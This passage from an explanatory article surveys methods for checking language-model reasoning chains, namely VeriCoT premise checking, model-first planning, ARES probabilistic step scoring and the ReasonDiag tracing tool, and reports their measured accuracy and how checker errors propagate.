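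Training gave a clearer benefit. Feng and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B either on randomly chosen chains from Claude or on chains that had passed the check. Training on the chains that passed raised accuracy by 3.8 points on ProofWriter (51.1% versus 47.3%) and by 1.2 points on BioASQ, compared with the random chains. They attribute the gain to the larger share of right answers among the chains that passed, so better premises may not have been the cause.

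Another risk is that a model asked to find premises for a step it has already written may invent one that fits. The solver would accept a false premise as long as it was consistent with the rest, so VeriCoT also has a language model judge the premises. That model judged that 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to a source were really in that source. It judged 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary. These figures are one model's assessments of another's output, and the paper concedes that a proof about the formulas does not guarantee that the original sentences are correct.

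### Writing out the problem first

VeriCoT looks for premises after the chain is complete. In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) instead have the language model state them before it plans. They first prompt it to list the things involved in a problem, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and the constraints, and they forbid it to attempt a solution at this stage. They then prompt it for a plan that uses only this list.

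The idea is sensible for borrowed premises, because the list lets a person or a program compare them with the problem before any step depends on them. In Nadia's case, a rate of 25 cents would be easy to spot, and a rule about free Sundays would have to appear among the constraints. The length of February would probably not be on the list, because nothing in the problem calls attention to it.

The evidence for the method is limited. Kumar and Rana tried it on tasks such as scheduling medication and planning routes, using models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and rated selected examples themselves. With the list, they judged constraint violations to be "low" and unstated assumptions "rare", compared with "medium" and "frequent" for an ordinary chain of thought. They give no success rates, so the size of any benefit is unknown. They also acknowledge that a mistake in the list directly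 affects the plan. If the list omits a condition, every later step lacks it too, and the instruction to use only the list discourages the model from rereading the problem to find it.

### Discounting steps that rest on doubtful ones

The systems described so far give each step a yes-or-no verdict, although a checker is often unsure. ARES, the method that You and colleagues tested on chains with invented rules, carries that uncertainty forward. A language model estimates the probability that a step follows from a set of premises, and ARES then keeps the step as a premise for later steps with that probability.

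Consider the due date in Nadia's chain. Suppose the judge gives step 2 a probability of only 0.2, because it doubts that February 2027 had 29 days. It gives step 3 (9 days late) a probability of 0.95 if step 2 is available as a premise, and 0.05 if it isn't. The score for step 3 is then:

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

A judge that took step 2 for granted would give step 3 a score of 0.95. In general, the score for step *k* is the sum, over every set *S* of earlier statements that might have been kept, of the probability of *S* times the probability that step *k* follows from *S*:

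*τ*ₖ = Σ Pr(*S*) × *E*(*S*, step *k*)

The number of possible sets doubles with each earlier statement, so ARES estimates the sum by sampling. It goes through the chain many times, keeps or drops each step at random according to its probability, and averages the results. You et al. prove that ln(2*m*/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) samples are enough for the estimates for all *m* steps to be within *ε* of their true values, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For ten steps, 265 samples keep every estimate within 0.1 with 90% probability. In practice, 17 samples did nearly as well, lowering the score by less than 0.05 on each of four benchmarks.

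The guarantee limits only the error due to sampling. Its "true value" is the judge's average output, so if the judge is wrong about February, more samples bring the estimate closer to the wrong score. When Qwen3-4B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score on long natural chains fell from 0.708 to 0.498, below the 0.579 of a method that ignores all earlier steps.

The advantage of discounting also depends on how one uses the scores. You et al. had several methods choose between a correct solution and a version with an error. When the methods used only the last step's score, ARES chose correctly in 66% of cases and no other method exceeded 31%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the other methods probably lost points for ties. When the scores of all steps were averaged, a simpler method that trusts every earlier step chose correctly in 79% of cases, compared with 73% for ARES.

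### When the checker is wrong

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system for human readers that combines several of these tests. GPT-5 splits a chain into sentences, sets aside those that make no checkable claim, and lists the premises of the rest. One part of the system looks up factual claims on the web, and another translates inferences into logic for a solver. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws arcs from them to the later steps that depend on them, so a reader can trace a bad result to its source.

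One participant used it on a 97-step chain about an arithmetic puzzle. She followed the red lines back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but then did not reduce that digit. Another participant examined a DeepSeek-R1 chain about a 1977 baseball season. The model had first recalled a player's statistics and marked them as uncertain, but later steps repeated them as fact without new evidence. This is an undischarged assumption, and it had to be found by tracing because the later sentences showed no sign of doubt.

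The 16 participants rated ReasonDiag's help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7, but the study didn't measure whether people found more errors with it than by reading the plain text.

The automatic checks were much less reliable. Ten annotators labelled 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 chains. Averaged over the chains, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found fewer (66%), but 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to accept false alarms because a reader can dismiss a flag more easily than find an unmarked error. ReasonDiag flags a claim when web sources conflict or when there are none.

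In 44.48% of the false alarms, the system flagged a step because it had wrongly judged an earlier one. In one chain, 18 consecutive flags resulted from rejecting the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (sums such as 1 + 2 + 3). For example, 3 + 4 + 5 is the fifth triangular number, 15, minus the second, 3. The search had found a related claim that was not equivalent, and the system treated it as a refutation. Only 8% of the flags in that chain were correct.

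So a checker can inherit errors in the same way as the chain it checks. Unnecessary links in Mukherjee and colleagues' premise graphs can cause this. A wrong score in ARES can too, because a true statement scored near zero is no longer available to support the steps that need it.

VeriCoT partly avoids this because its published procedure records an ungrounded step as an error but still adds it to the established statements, so one mistaken verdict doesn't make every later step look unsupported. However, a later step that relies on a real fabrication isn't itself flagged. Flagging every step that depends on a flagged one would catch these inherited errors, but it would also produce a burst of false alarms whenever the first flag was wrong.

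Passing doubt on to later steps does less harm if the two kinds of flag are kept apart. A reader who knows that 18 flags depend on one verdict about triangular numbers can clear them all by checking that one statement. Removing every propagated false alarm would raise the share of correct flags from 31% to roughly 44%, if the average over the chains holds for the flags as a whole. More than half of the false alarms would remain, because in those cases the system misjudged the step itself.
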